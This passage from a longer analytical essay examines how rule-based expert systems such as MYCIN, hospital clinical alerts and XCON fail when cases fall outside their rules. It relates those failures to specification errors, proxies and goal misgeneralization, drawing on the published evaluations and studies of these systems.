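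Buchanan lists six things a program can do about missing information: stop, ask, infer the value, use a default, guess, or skip the item and use what it has. Only some programs check a default later. Suppose a program assumes a weight of 70 kilograms whenever nobody enters one, and the patient is two months old. One rule uses the age and another uses the weight, though no two-month-old weighs 70 kilograms. The program's reasoning is then incoherent, even though each rule works as its author intended.

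An expert system can give a confident wrong answer when every condition in its rules is met and every conclusion follows, but the rules don't fit the case. McCarthy's example is MYCIN's advice on cholera, which dealt with the bacterium but not with the dehydration that would probably kill the patient first. The wrong answer has the same format as a good one and may have the same certainty factor.

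Of these four failures, only the default readily produces incoherence, and only when it conflicts with something else the program holds. So it is not generally true that hand-written rules fail incoherently. But an orderly failure doesn't imply that the program is pursuing a wrong goal, because a fixed routine can be orderly too. None of these examples shows a program overcoming an obstacle to reach its wrong conclusion.

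### The car with measles

The best-known story about brittleness comes from Lenat. In it, someone gives a program for diagnosing skin diseases the facts about a rusty old car, and the program diagnoses measles. The usual versions don't name the program or say who ran it and when, so the story is better treated as an illustration than as a test result, though people often repeat it as if it had happened.

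A hypothetical program might have a single rule: if the patient has reddish-brown spots that began in one area and spread, there is fairly good evidence of measles. The program prompts the user for the colour of the spots and then for how they developed. The owner of a rusty car answers both questions truthfully, so the rule's conditions are met and the program reports measles. The programmer never included the condition "the patient is a person", because every patient in the test cases was one.

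The story therefore illustrates a confident and orderly wrong answer. It also shows why brittleness is hard to remove one rule at a time. A rule that rejects cars is easy to add, but the program would still accept a doll, or a child who has been playing with a felt-tip pen, and the list of such exceptions has no obvious end. McCarthy thought common sense was needed for this reason, and he admitted that it had proved very difficult to express formally.

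The story is much weaker as evidence of danger. No doctor would ask for a diagnosis of a car, and anyone who did would see that the answer was absurd. The cases that matter are those where the patient looks ordinary and the answer looks reasonable. Whether people notice the mistake in those cases depends on the users as much as on the program.

### Can the user catch the mistake?

One can reasonably argue that brittle systems are fairly safe because people can see when they fail. McCarthy says that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense, provided the user has some and understands the program's limitations. In the cholera case, he expects the physician to know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. The experts he asked disagreed about whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some thought it would be all right if someone kept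 its knowledge up to date. Others said it wasn't close to usable except in experiments, because it couldn't detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this second view came partly from programmers' habit of thinking that users are idiots.

A year later, David Woods, a researcher at Westinghouse, questioned in *Cognitive Technologies* whether users could do the job that this argument gives them. He imagined a typical computer consultant. The program selects what information to collect, the user supplies it, and the program offers a solution that the user can accept or override. The user's role is to collect data and filter out bad answers. Woods pointed out that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions, or how much expertise they need to recognize a case beyond the machine's abilities.

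He suggested describing the filter by how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones and by how much evidence the user wants before rejecting an answer. The second depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Both matter. Suppose, for example, that a program gives 100 answers on familiar cases and 90 are right. A suspicious user rejects 60 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones, which makes six justified rejections and nine mistaken ones. Having been wrong in most of these disputes, the user may well become more trusting and start to reject only 20 percent of wrong answers and 1 percent of right ones.

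On familiar cases, this is a sensible adjustment, since the user accepts only eight wrong answers in 100 cases. If the program is then given 100 unfamiliar cases and gets only 20 right, a user with the same habits accepts 64 of the 80 wrong answers. To do better, the user has to notice that the cases are unfamiliar, which the program failed to detect.

Woods also writes that users are responsible for the outcome and in principle have the authority to overrule the program, but may never do so because the consequences for them of being wrong would be too serious. Some users instead reject all of the program's answers. He worries that people who spend their time checking a machine's answers will lose the skill needed to check them.

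An explanation from the program may help users notice brittleness, and MYCIN could give one. But an explanation that lists the rules behind a conclusion shows only the factors the program used, so the user still has to think of what it left out.

Even a failure that everyone can see may take a lot of work to fix. Woods quotes a complaint about programs that lay out integrated circuits. If the program finishes with five wires unconnected, the engineer is supposed to connect them, but has no idea why the program put everything else where it did. The engineer therefore has to think through the whole problem from the beginning.

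Woods's argument concerned a hypothetical system, and he left readers to judge how many real ones resembled it. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, then studied technicians who used an expert system for troubleshooting. A decade later, Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton studied flight planners whose computer sometimes gave poor advice. Both experiments broadly found that people did worse when they let the machine lead than when they worked on the problem themselves. The participants were trained for their work, yet the machine's advice still affected how they thought about the problem, which counts against the idea that competent users will reliably catch a brittle system's mistakes.

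### When hospital alerts go wrong

Hospitals provide evidence from ordinary use. Many electronic patient records contain if-then rules that alert doctors when, for instance, a test is due. These rules are much simpler than MYCIN's, and most don't form long chains. But people write them by hand, and thousands of doctors use them for years, so there are records of what happened when they went wrong.

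In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated from normal days how many alerts the hospital should have seen, allowing for the long-term trend and quiet weekends, and compared that with the actual number.

| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How people found out |
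|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | The alert failed during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking and left them blank | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers looked at graphs of all 201 active alerts |
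| Many alerts at once | A software upgrade changed how the program handled variables | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users reported it immediately |
| Drugs such as aspirin for patients with heart disease | An outside service began to report that no drug belonged to this class | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

The two malfunctions that produced extra alerts lasted days or weeks, while the two that suppressed alerts lasted years, because extra alerts are easier to notice than missing ones. During the faulty upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests, an error any doctor would notice. When a reminder fails to appear, the doctor sees no error to report.

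The amiodarone alert's failure was especially hard to notice because it was gradual. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. The rule applied only after a year of treatment, so the change had no effect for the first year. After that, the alert failed for every new patient, but the total number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers happened to choose this alert to demonstrate the system.

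Someone had broken and repaired the lead-test rule without recording either change, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. The rule's blank conditions counted as false for every child, so it never applied. The researchers suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. The tests at the time would have covered that rule, not others that should have stayed the same.

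The lead test and the upgrade were ordinary software faults, because someone changed the program and broke it. The rules about amiodarone and heart disease fit the term "brittleness" better. Nobody changed either rule, and each kept running in circumstances it wasn't designed for. When the drug-classification service failed, the rule also fell back on a default. It treated an empty list of drugs as "this patient takes none of them", when the list should have meant "no information".

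The four cases suggest that incoherent failures are easier to notice than orderly ones. The faulty upgrade produced the output closest to incoherent, a set of recommendations that couldn't all apply to any one patient, and users noticed at once. The amiodarone rule gave correct advice about some patients and none about others, and the failure went unnoticed for more than three years. Four cases from one hospital can't show how often this happens. The researchers counted alerts rather than patients. One patient can trigger the same alert several times, so fewer patients than alerts were affected, and nobody has shown how many were harmed.

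The researchers then asked chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computing, about their own experience. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds saw at least one a year. The researchers recruited them through a professional mailing list and call the sample unrepresentative. People who had seen malfunctions were probably more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that the Boston hospital was probably not unusual.

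In 2018, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, gathered a larger collection of 68 usable cases from 14 sites across the United States, partly through 92 interviews at five organizations. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in its design, and new codes or terms that nobody had added to the rule. In one case, doctors could prescribe a new brand of carbamazepine, but the rule that reminded them to check the drug's level in the blood didn't include that brand.

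Users' reports were the most common way of discovering a malfunction, but interviews and surveys can only turn up malfunctions that somebody already knows about. Wright and colleagues therefore also searched records of how often alerts appeared, and found several malfunctions that the hospitals hadn't known about. Any list of discovered failures leaves out the undiscovered ones, so it makes discovery look easier than it is. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal study from 2022, notes that people have attributed serious clinical lapses to decision-support systems, and that some of these lapses harmed patients.

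An alert can fail when a drug it checks for acquires a new use. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions in which a rule ignored or mishandled how a patient takes a drug. One organization had an alert for smokers who weren't receiving any medicine to help them quit. It checked for several drugs, including varenicline, which had for years been a tablet for quitting smoking. In 2021, American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. After the spray was added to the drug database, the rule counted smokers who were prescribed it as already receiving medicine to help them quit. The organization found out because one of the researchers saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and thought to check.

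In the terms of the last section, "takes varenicline" was a proxy for "is getting help to quit", and it stopped being a reliable one when the spray arrived. The rule worked exactly as written, so this was a specification error, although it did no damage before the spray arrived. It wasn't goal misgeneralization, because no training had produced the rule and "check the list, then show or suppress the alert" describes its behaviour completely. Still, it failed in a similar way to the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

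In the same study, users also helped correct a faulty rule. An alert recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, a drug that prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, even when they used it as eye drops and didn't need the tests. Doctors who dismissed the alert left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and someone read them and fixed the rule. The doctors could notice this error because the alert interrupted them. At several organizations, a similar mistake about eye drops suppressed reminders to give heart patients a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so doctors had no alert to dismiss or comment on.

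Wright and colleagues recommend that rule authors consider limiting a rule to drugs that act on the whole body, even if no other form of the drug exists yet. They also suggest an automatic notice whenever a known drug becomes available in a new form. Both measures state where a rule stops applying, as Bobrow and colleagues had asked in 1986. They work for limits that someone has thought of, and Wright and colleagues thought of these after seeing the rules fail.

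## MYCIN: advice on cases its rules did not cover

Within its intended range, MYCIN gave advice about as good as a specialist's. The best evidence comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), which describes a blinded experiment on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Critics found different kinds of failure, mostly outside that range. One failure, MYCIN's advice on cholera, looks at first like competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

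### Ten cases of meningitis

The experiment tested drug choices made before the laboratory had identified the cause of the infection. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with at most three viral cases.

MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The eight, who had no connection with the project, were five specialists on the faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. With the treatment the hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

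Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, which they saw in random order and a standard format. They didn't know that a computer program had produced some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge considered it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the prescription, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
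|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the hospital gave | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but the low scores of the student and the resident could explain most of that difference. The results are good evidence that MYCIN did as well as the specialists, but not that it did better.

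In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted two drugs. Still, MYCIN never missed a treatable cause. The county hospital's doctors didn't either, but they did it by prescribing freely. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

Two earlier evaluations, on blood infections, had disappointed MYCIN's builders. Most of the experts approved of its advice in about 75 percent of cases, but the builders wanted at least 90 percent before doctors used the program. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by the MYCIN group, the meningitis experiment suggested that 90 percent was unrealistic, because no Stanford specialist won majority approval in more than five cases out of ten.

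Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, later examined how often the judges agreed with each other. Two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. If they had accepted prescriptions at random, at the same average rate, they would have agreed about 50 percent of the time. This much disagreement moves everyone's score towards the middle and makes it hard to tell a good prescriber from an excellent one. Letsinger also scored the judges' own prescriptions where he could match them with ones the other judges had rated, and half of the judges scored higher than MYCIN.

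### What the ratings could not show

All ten patients had meningitis, so the experiment doesn't show how MYCIN behaved on other diseases. The builders also judged its advice against expert opinion rather than patient outcomes, which was reasonable because some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. But this meant MYCIN counted as correct whenever it agreed with the experts, even if they were all wrong. In the builders' own example, MYCIN makes no mistake by this standard when it recommends drugs against four likely bacteria and the laboratory then finds a fifth that no expert expected.

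The judges were also told to consider only the choice of drugs. If a patient had urgently needed some other treatment as well, they would not have marked MYCIN down for leaving it out. The experiment therefore couldn't have exposed a failure like the one with cholera.

In the second of the two earlier evaluations, one judge objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. MYCIN's builders attributed the objection to prejudice about the proper role of computers in medicine, and they hid MYCIN's identity in the meningitis experiment to remove such bias. McCarthy's account of what MYCIN could represent gives the objection some support, though the judge may also have been prejudiced.

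The builders meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978. One reason they give in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* is that most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. Because MYCIN never went into ordinary use, there is no record of its mistakes on real patients whose cases fell outside its range. The only evidence is odd cases that people typed in to see what would happen, and arguments from the rules.

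### Bacteria that are not on the list

MYCIN chose its diagnosis from a fixed list of 120 organisms. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, rules linked only 25 of these directly to evidence about the patient. MYCIN could consider the others through tables or earlier culture results. It also needed information on which drugs worked against each organism on the list.

MYCIN could reject an unlisted bacterium, with the reply "unrecognized response", only if the doctor knew its name and typed it in. If an unlisted bacterium had infected a patient's blood and the laboratory hadn't identified it yet, the doctor would have no name to type. MYCIN would then weigh the evidence for the organisms on its list and recommend drugs against the most likely ones. The same missing knowledge could therefore lead to a refusal in one consultation and ordinary-looking advice in another.

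MYCIN also accepted some impossible answers. McCarthy once told it that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and it didn't flag an error. Yet MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which the builders had added to prevent pointless lines of questioning. Presumably no rule connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy, so the program could record both that the patient wasn't pregnant and that he had amniotic fluid. This failure is incoherent, although the contradiction came from the user. The builders report that people without medical training, including one of themselves, ran into similar bugs out of ignorance.

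### Why the advice on cholera left out the fluids

McCarthy told MYCIN that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy presumes that the drug would kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die first.

He reports only what he typed and what MYCIN recommended, so we have to infer how it chose the treatment. He had already named the organism, which left little to diagnose. MYCIN probably looked up the drugs that work against that organism and chose one that the patient could take.

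Fluids are missing from the advice because MYCIN had no way to represent illness or death. McCarthy adds in *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), a later part of the same lecture, that MYCIN never predicted what a treatment would do. Its rules went straight from facts about the patient to a recommendation. A doctor couldn't ask what would happen if she gave penicillin, or when the patient would be ready to go home. The doctors who supplied the rules had predicted the effects of treatment, but the rules included only the conclusions they drew from those predictions.

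McCarthy thinks MYCIN could do without predictions because its subject was so narrow, though he says he might change his mind if he knew more about bacterial diseases. Cholera is harder because the damaged intestines are losing fluid while the antibiotic is killing the bacteria. Someone has to compare the two processes to see that the patient may die before the drug has worked. McCarthy said in 1984 that finding a convenient way to express what people know about simultaneous events was a major unsolved problem of AI.

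McCarthy assumes that the physician will have the diarrhoea treated anyway. This is reasonable for cholera, because the diarrhoea that MYCIN leaves untreated is the most obvious symptom. The assumption is less safe for diseases in which the missing treatment is harder to guess.

### What the goal rule aims at

To judge whether MYCIN was pursuing a wrong goal, it helps to know what "goal" meant inside the program. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, studied its rules closely when he tried to use them in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) gives the rule from which every consultation starts, Rule 92. It has three conditions and a conclusion:

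1. Gather information about the cultures taken from the patient and the treatment that the patient is receiving.
2. Determine whether the organisms growing in the cultures require treatment.
3. Consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms that the treatment should cover.
4. Then determine the best recommendation for treatment.

Clancey points out that Rule 92, though written as an if-then rule, is really a procedure, because the order of its conditions matters. The top-level goal is named REGIMEN. Clancey calls it a placeholder, like the name of a subroutine in an ordinary program.

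A goal in MYCIN was a question to settle, such as which kind of meningitis the patient had. The program achieved a goal once it had tried all the rules that could help answer it. It achieved the goal REGIMEN by making a recommendation, whether or not the patient took the drugs, the bacteria died or the patient lived. MYCIN could not check these outcomes later, because its design assumed a fixed set of facts about the patient.

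The patient's welfare influenced the recommendation. MYCIN checked for allergies, pregnancy, liver disease and other reasons to avoid a drug. The experts also considered the danger of missing an organism when they assigned certainty factors to rules, so MYCIN might recommend treatment for a fairly unlikely organism if it would be dangerous to ignore. But the experts had done this weighing in advance, and MYCIN applied the results without a separate aim of keeping the patient alive.

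### Is the cholera advice a capability failure?

Whether MYCIN had a faulty specification depends on which goal we think was intended. Its builders wanted advice on antibiotics, at first for infections of the blood and later also for meningitis. Cholera is an infection of the intestines, so it lay outside what they had specified, and MYCIN may even have chosen a suitable antibiotic. The advice fails only by the broader goal of getting the patient properly treated, which McCarthy had in mind and which is the natural goal for a doctor. The specification left out part of that goal because the builders had deliberately given MYCIN a small part of the doctor's job.

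MYCIN kept some of its competence, since it recommended a drug that would presumably kill the bacteria. But this is weak evidence of skill, because the user had already named the organism. In the meningitis cases, MYCIN had the much harder task of working out which organisms were likely.

Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether MYCIN could have achieved the intended goal. It had no means of treating dehydration, so by that definition this is a capability failure, however purposeful the advice looks. One could object that the failure is easy to fix by adding a rule: if the organism is the cholera bacterium, also advise the doctor to replace the lost fluid.

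The quick-tuning test is useful because it can reveal an ability that a system already has, but a person who writes a cholera rule for MYCIN is supplying the ability. Taken literally, the test does support this objection, since writing one rule is quick compared with writing almost 500, and MYCIN could use the new rule immediately. MYCIN would then have been capable of treating cholera all along and would merely have pursued the wrong goal. By the same reasoning, though, MYCIN was capable of giving any advice that somebody could write into a rule, and no rule-based program could ever have a capability failure.

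The new rule wouldn't accomplish much either. MYCIN recommended only drugs, so a programmer would first have to add another kind of treatment. Even then, the rule would give the same reminder for a mildly ill adult and a dying infant. To advise on how much fluid to give, and how fast, MYCIN would have to represent fluid loss and how it changes over time, and accept new measurements as the patient's condition changed.

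The MYCIN group's experience suggests these are large changes. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, experts could alter the medical concepts fairly easily, but a substantial change to the underlying framework meant rethinking all of its parts. The group abandoned the framework when it built VM, a program that followed a patient's condition over time. The builders also admit they were always tempted to add rules before reconsidering their basic concepts.

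Even the medical concepts were harder to change than the rules' tidy form made them look. Clancey reports that the meaning of "significance", which helped MYCIN decide whether an organism needed treatment, had gradually widened to cover both evidence of an infection and evidence that a culture wasn't contaminated. The advice could still be correct, but anyone modifying the rules first had to work out what the word meant in each one. When Clancey reorganized MYCIN's knowledge for a new program, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the original authors to sort out the meanings.

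To add *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, to MYCIN, an expert would have to supply its properties and the drugs that work against it. MYCIN already had the same kind of knowledge about 120 other organisms. Treating dehydration, however, requires new kinds of knowledge and a different way of handling time. MYCIN's failure to treat it is therefore still a capability failure, if "quick tuning" is read as a test of what the system already has.

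"Kill the bacteria" may still describe MYCIN's behaviour better than a fixed routine does. The two descriptions predict different actions when something obstructs treatment. McCarthy imagines an antibiotic that works only if the patient has no fever. Someone trying to kill the bacteria would bring the fever down, check that it was gone and then give the drug, but MYCIN couldn't make such a plan. McCarthy also mentions patients who won't take a bad-tasting medicine unless someone convinces them that they need it, which MYCIN had no information about.

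MYCIN could switch to another drug if the patient was allergic to its first choice, but only because its builders had foreseen allergies. Its cholera advice fits a simple routine of finding the drugs that work against the organism and leaving out those the patient can't take. This routine also explains why MYCIN would do nothing about a fever that blocked the drug. A goal of killing the bacteria would not explain this, because a system with that goal would have a reason to treat the fever. Readers can easily see a purpose in "two weeks of tetracycline" because a doctor who wrote it would have had one.

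### The rule against tetracycline for young children

Another of MYCIN's rules about tetracycline could go wrong for a different reason. If the patient is less than eight years old, the rule is not to prescribe the drug. Clancey fills in the reasoning that connects the child's age with this advice:

tetracycline in a young child → deposits of the drug in growing bones → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change in the body → don't give tetracycline

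MYCIN's rule contained only the beginning and the end of this chain. Clancey doesn't think the experts consciously went through the steps in between and then left them out. When he asked physicians to justify the rules they followed, very often they couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. They could follow the rules without knowing the reasons because the steps in between are generally the same in every case.

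The reasons behind a rule matter when a case is unusual. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill the child but the infection might, so a doctor may have to accept black teeth and prescribe the drug. "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it," he writes. MYCIN could not do this, because the rule contained nothing about teeth or the reason for protecting them.

Take two six-year-olds with serious infections. Either penicillin or tetracycline would cure the first child, while only tetracycline would cure the second. The rule excludes tetracycline for both of them. It protects the first child's teeth at no cost, but it may cost the second child her life. (These cases are invented, and Clancey's argument also rests on reading the rule, not on a consultation in which it did harm.)

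The second child's case resembles a proxy more than a gap in MYCIN's knowledge. With cholera, MYCIN gave no advice about dehydration because it had no knowledge of it. Here it has a rule about exactly the decision the doctor faces, and the rule's condition is met, but the rule steers the advice in the wrong direction. The rule uses "under eight" as a proxy for "this drug would do more harm than good", which works only as long as another drug is available. A similar mismatch occurred in CoinRun when the coin was no longer at the right-hand end of the level.

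The tetracycline rule would also be easier to repair than the cholera advice. An expert could limit the rule to cases in which another drug covers the likely organisms. MYCIN already had information about age, organisms and which drugs work against them, so this change would mostly rearrange existing knowledge. By the quick-tuning test, MYCIN was therefore much closer to being able to give the right advice here than in the cholera case.

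The failure is still a specification error rather than goal misgeneralization, because people wrote the rule. MYCIN also didn't have the unintended goal of protecting children's teeth. If a nine-year-old's permanent teeth were late in forming, anyone trying to protect teeth would hesitate to give her tetracycline, but MYCIN would follow its fixed routine and treat her like any other child over the age limit.

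A doctor could overrule MYCIN, but only if she already knew the reason for the rule. When a user typed "WHY", MYCIN showed the rule it was trying to apply, because it did not store the reason for it. A specialist who remembers the effect on teeth can recognize the exception, but a student who has learned only the rule can't. This was one of the problems Clancey encountered in GUIDON.

Some of MYCIN's other conditions were also stand-ins. Under one rule, alcoholism in a patient with bacterial meningitis was evidence for two particular bacteria, but only if the patient was over 17. The rule's writers added the age limit, which had no medical basis, to save the user a question, because they assumed that minors aren't alcoholics. Clancey explains that alcoholism is evidence for these bacteria because it lets bacteria from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the body's defences. Both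 effects would apply to a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, but this rule would never lead MYCIN to ask whether she drinks, so other rules would have to identify the two bacteria as possible causes.

Clancey also describes a real outbreak that he thinks MYCIN couldn't have diagnosed with its rules. Meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus from California's San Joaquin Valley, appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Doctors would normally expect such patients to have travelled to the Valley, but newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area, so people were catching the disease at home. A human expert could make sense of this by knowing that the disease comes from contact with the organism, and that travel to the Valley had only been a sign of that contact.

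## XCON: missing knowledge, missing goal tests and unwanted completions

Unlike MYCIN, XCON went into daily use, and technicians built computers from its diagrams, so staff in Digital's plants had reason to complain when it went wrong. Most of the recorded problems were ordinary, such as faulty or missing rules. One complaint, however, was that XCON did something the plant staff didn't want, although it did it well and exactly as its designers had intended.

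### Recognizing the next step

McDermott first expected XCON to work by "generate and test". Some rules would propose a way to extend a partial configuration, and others would accept or reject the proposal. A program like this can build on a bad proposal for a while, then backtrack when it fails.

XCON needed very little search. At almost every step, its rules had enough information to pick an acceptable next move, so it could build a single configuration from start to finish. McDermott calls this method Match because the program mostly matches the conditions of its rules against the current state of the order.

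According to McDermott's 1980 report, Match works only if the information available at each step is enough to choose that step and each decision affects only matters that are still open. Tape drives illustrate the second condition. One "master" drive could control up to seven "slave" drives, and each master took up a place on a data connection called a massbus. If an order had too many slaves, XCON added a part that turned one of them into a master. It therefore had to pair slaves with masters before it gave the masters their places. If it had assigned the places first, it might have filled the massbuses before finding that it needed another master. Human configurers, especially novices, often made decisions in the wrong order and had to undo them.

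In one subtask, which didn't fit the method, XCON did check a result and look for another way to reach it. The modules on another connection, the unibus, have a best sequence, but a customer's boxes may not have room for them that way. XCON tried the best sequence first. If that failed, it tried again with looser requirements, then with still looser ones, and if those failed too, it added another box to the order and started again. The first attempt was good enough for 18 of 20 sample orders, and the other two took three attempts each.

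### Finished, or out of rules?

XCON's rules came in groups, one for each subtask, such as assigning power supplies. In the prototype, each group included a rule that was supposed to test whether the subtask was complete, but the rule's only condition was that the subtask was under way. Because XCON preferred more specific rules, this rule applied only when no other rule did.

McDermott had planned to replace at least some of the empty tests with real ones, and to add rules that would recognize when a configuration was going wrong. He concluded that neither was necessary. If no other rule in the group applied, XCON had done all it could, and it moved on to the next subtask. When he and three colleagues rewrote the program in 1980, they removed about 100 of the empty tests, which didn't reduce XCON's ability to check its work because these rules had never checked anything.

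The subtasks themselves were only names. XCON had rules for what to do while it was assigning power supplies, but no description of what a properly powered computer is. Four of the rules for this subtask, simplified from McDermott's translations, show what this meant in practice:

- P1: if a module in a cabinet has space for a power supply and no supply is available, add one to the order.
- P2: if a module in a cabinet has space for a power supply and a supply is available, install it.
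- P3: if the module is a unibus adaptor and a supply is available but a regulator is not, add a regulator to the order.
- P4: if the module is a unibus adaptor and both a supply and a regulator are available, install both.

Suppose an order includes a unibus adaptor and a power supply but no regulator. The table compares a version of XCON that has all four rules with an imaginary version whose experts never mentioned regulators.

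| Cycle | All four rules | P1 and P2 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P3 adds a regulator to the order | P2 installs the supply |
| 2 | P4 installs the supply and the regulator | No rule matches, so the subtask ends |
| 3 | No rule matches, so the subtask ends | |

The first configuration is complete and the second lacks a regulator, but the engine ends the subtask for the same reason in both cases. Nothing in working memory marks the second as deficient, because only the missing rules, P3 and P4, specified that an adaptor needs a regulator.

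A real goal test, such as a rule that checks whether every unibus adaptor has a regulator, would probably not solve this, because anyone who can write that test already knows enough to write P3 and P4. McDermott says that no simple test establishes whether a configuration is complete, because the answer depends on particular knowledge about every component. A test based on the same interviews as the other rules would probably have the same gaps, though it could still catch a slip, such as a mistyped condition that stopped P3 from applying. An expert who read the diagrams or a technician who tried to build the machine had to catch errors caused by knowledge that nobody had supplied.

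XCON did provide one useful warning by listing the parts it had not used. In a sample order from December 1979, the customer had ten disk drives of one type and a single controller, which could support eight. XCON configured eight drives, listed the other two as unused, and noted that someone might have forgotten a second controller. The list exposed this gap because the extra drives could not be connected. When a necessary part is missing and no rule calls for it, no parts are left over, so the list does not reveal the omission.

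### Fifty test orders and the year that followed

In October and November 1979, Digital tested XCON on its 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts examined the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They worked through the orders in groups of ten. After each group, McDermott corrected the rules, an engineer corrected the component descriptions, and XCON ran the faulty orders again along with the next ten.

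XCON made 12 mistakes. Ten concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out, and all 12 were easy to fix. The experts were extremely impressed and recommended that at least one plant start using XCON regularly.

| Period | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 1979 | 50 | 12 mistakes |
| After the test, to April 1980 | More than 300 | Nine unacceptable configurations |
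| May to December 1980 | All those the plants ran through XCON | Problem reports on about 40 percent |

People at Digital had expected XCON to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly soon, and the figures up to April 1980 suggest it already did. The problem reports that followed disturbed many of these people.

A problem report did not always mean that XCON had failed. The staff who supervised it in the plants filled out a form whenever they believed a configuration was wrong, and Vaidis Mongirdas, the engineer in charge of the component descriptions, then looked for the cause. McDermott says that the problems were spread fairly evenly over five causes:

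- an incorrect description of a component
- an incorrect rule
- missing knowledge
- an error in the data someone had entered
- confusion on the part of the person reporting, with no fault at all.

If each report had one cause and the causes were spread exactly evenly, each cause accounted for about 8 percent of orders. Incorrect and missing rules would then have affected about 16 percent of orders, and incorrect component descriptions another 8 percent. The total of 24 percent matches the original test's rate of 24 mistakes per hundred orders. The comparison is rough, since one order in the test may have contained several mistakes and most of the mistakes were small. Still, the test had already shown that new orders regularly exposed gaps in XCON's knowledge. The result looked better because XCON got every order right after the corrections, but this shows only that the corrections worked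 on the orders that had prompted them.

The nine unacceptable configurations in more than 300 orders are harder to reconcile with the later reports. Part of the explanation may be that experts had judged those configurations unacceptable, whereas a supervisor could file a report on suspicion alone. The rewrite had also reduced the program from about 750 rules to 500, so the plants were presumably no longer using the version that the experts had tested, though McDermott doesn't blame the rewrite. By June 1980 the average order had significantly more components than before, and during the rest of the year XCON spread to all of Digital's American assembly plants and to a second model of computer.

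McDermott's explanation is that XCON was still "a very inexperienced configurer" at the end of the test because it had encountered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Figures in his earlier report support this. Excluding rules that only printed results, about a third of XCON's rules applied on all 20 sample orders, and another third applied on none. Those orders couldn't reveal mistakes in the rules that never applied. McDermott suspected that 200 orders would have brought nearly all the rules into use, but even then many would have applied only a few times, and an order might still need a rule that didn't exist.

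### How a mistake became a rule

The experts left out knowledge unintentionally. When McDermott was building the prototype, he asked them what to do in each subtask and pressed them for exceptions, and they usually assured him that he had everything. Then they saw XCON's output, looked at him strangely and asked how it could have done that. Most of the conditions they had left out seemed obvious once somebody explained them. For two subtasks, the experts swore that he had all the relevant knowledge, so he wrote fixed procedures instead of rules. The experts were wrong again, and the rewrite replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

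McDermott repaired XCON by a method he calls "rule splitting". He first found the rule responsible for the mistake, which was usually easy because he could see which subtask it had occurred in. Then he asked the expert what the right action was and how to recognize when it was needed. If the answer depended on a fact that XCON already had, he copied the rule and added a condition to the copy. If it depended on a new fact, he also had to write rules to obtain that fact. P2 and P4 have the form that such a split produces, since P4 repeats P2 but adds the adaptor and the regulator.

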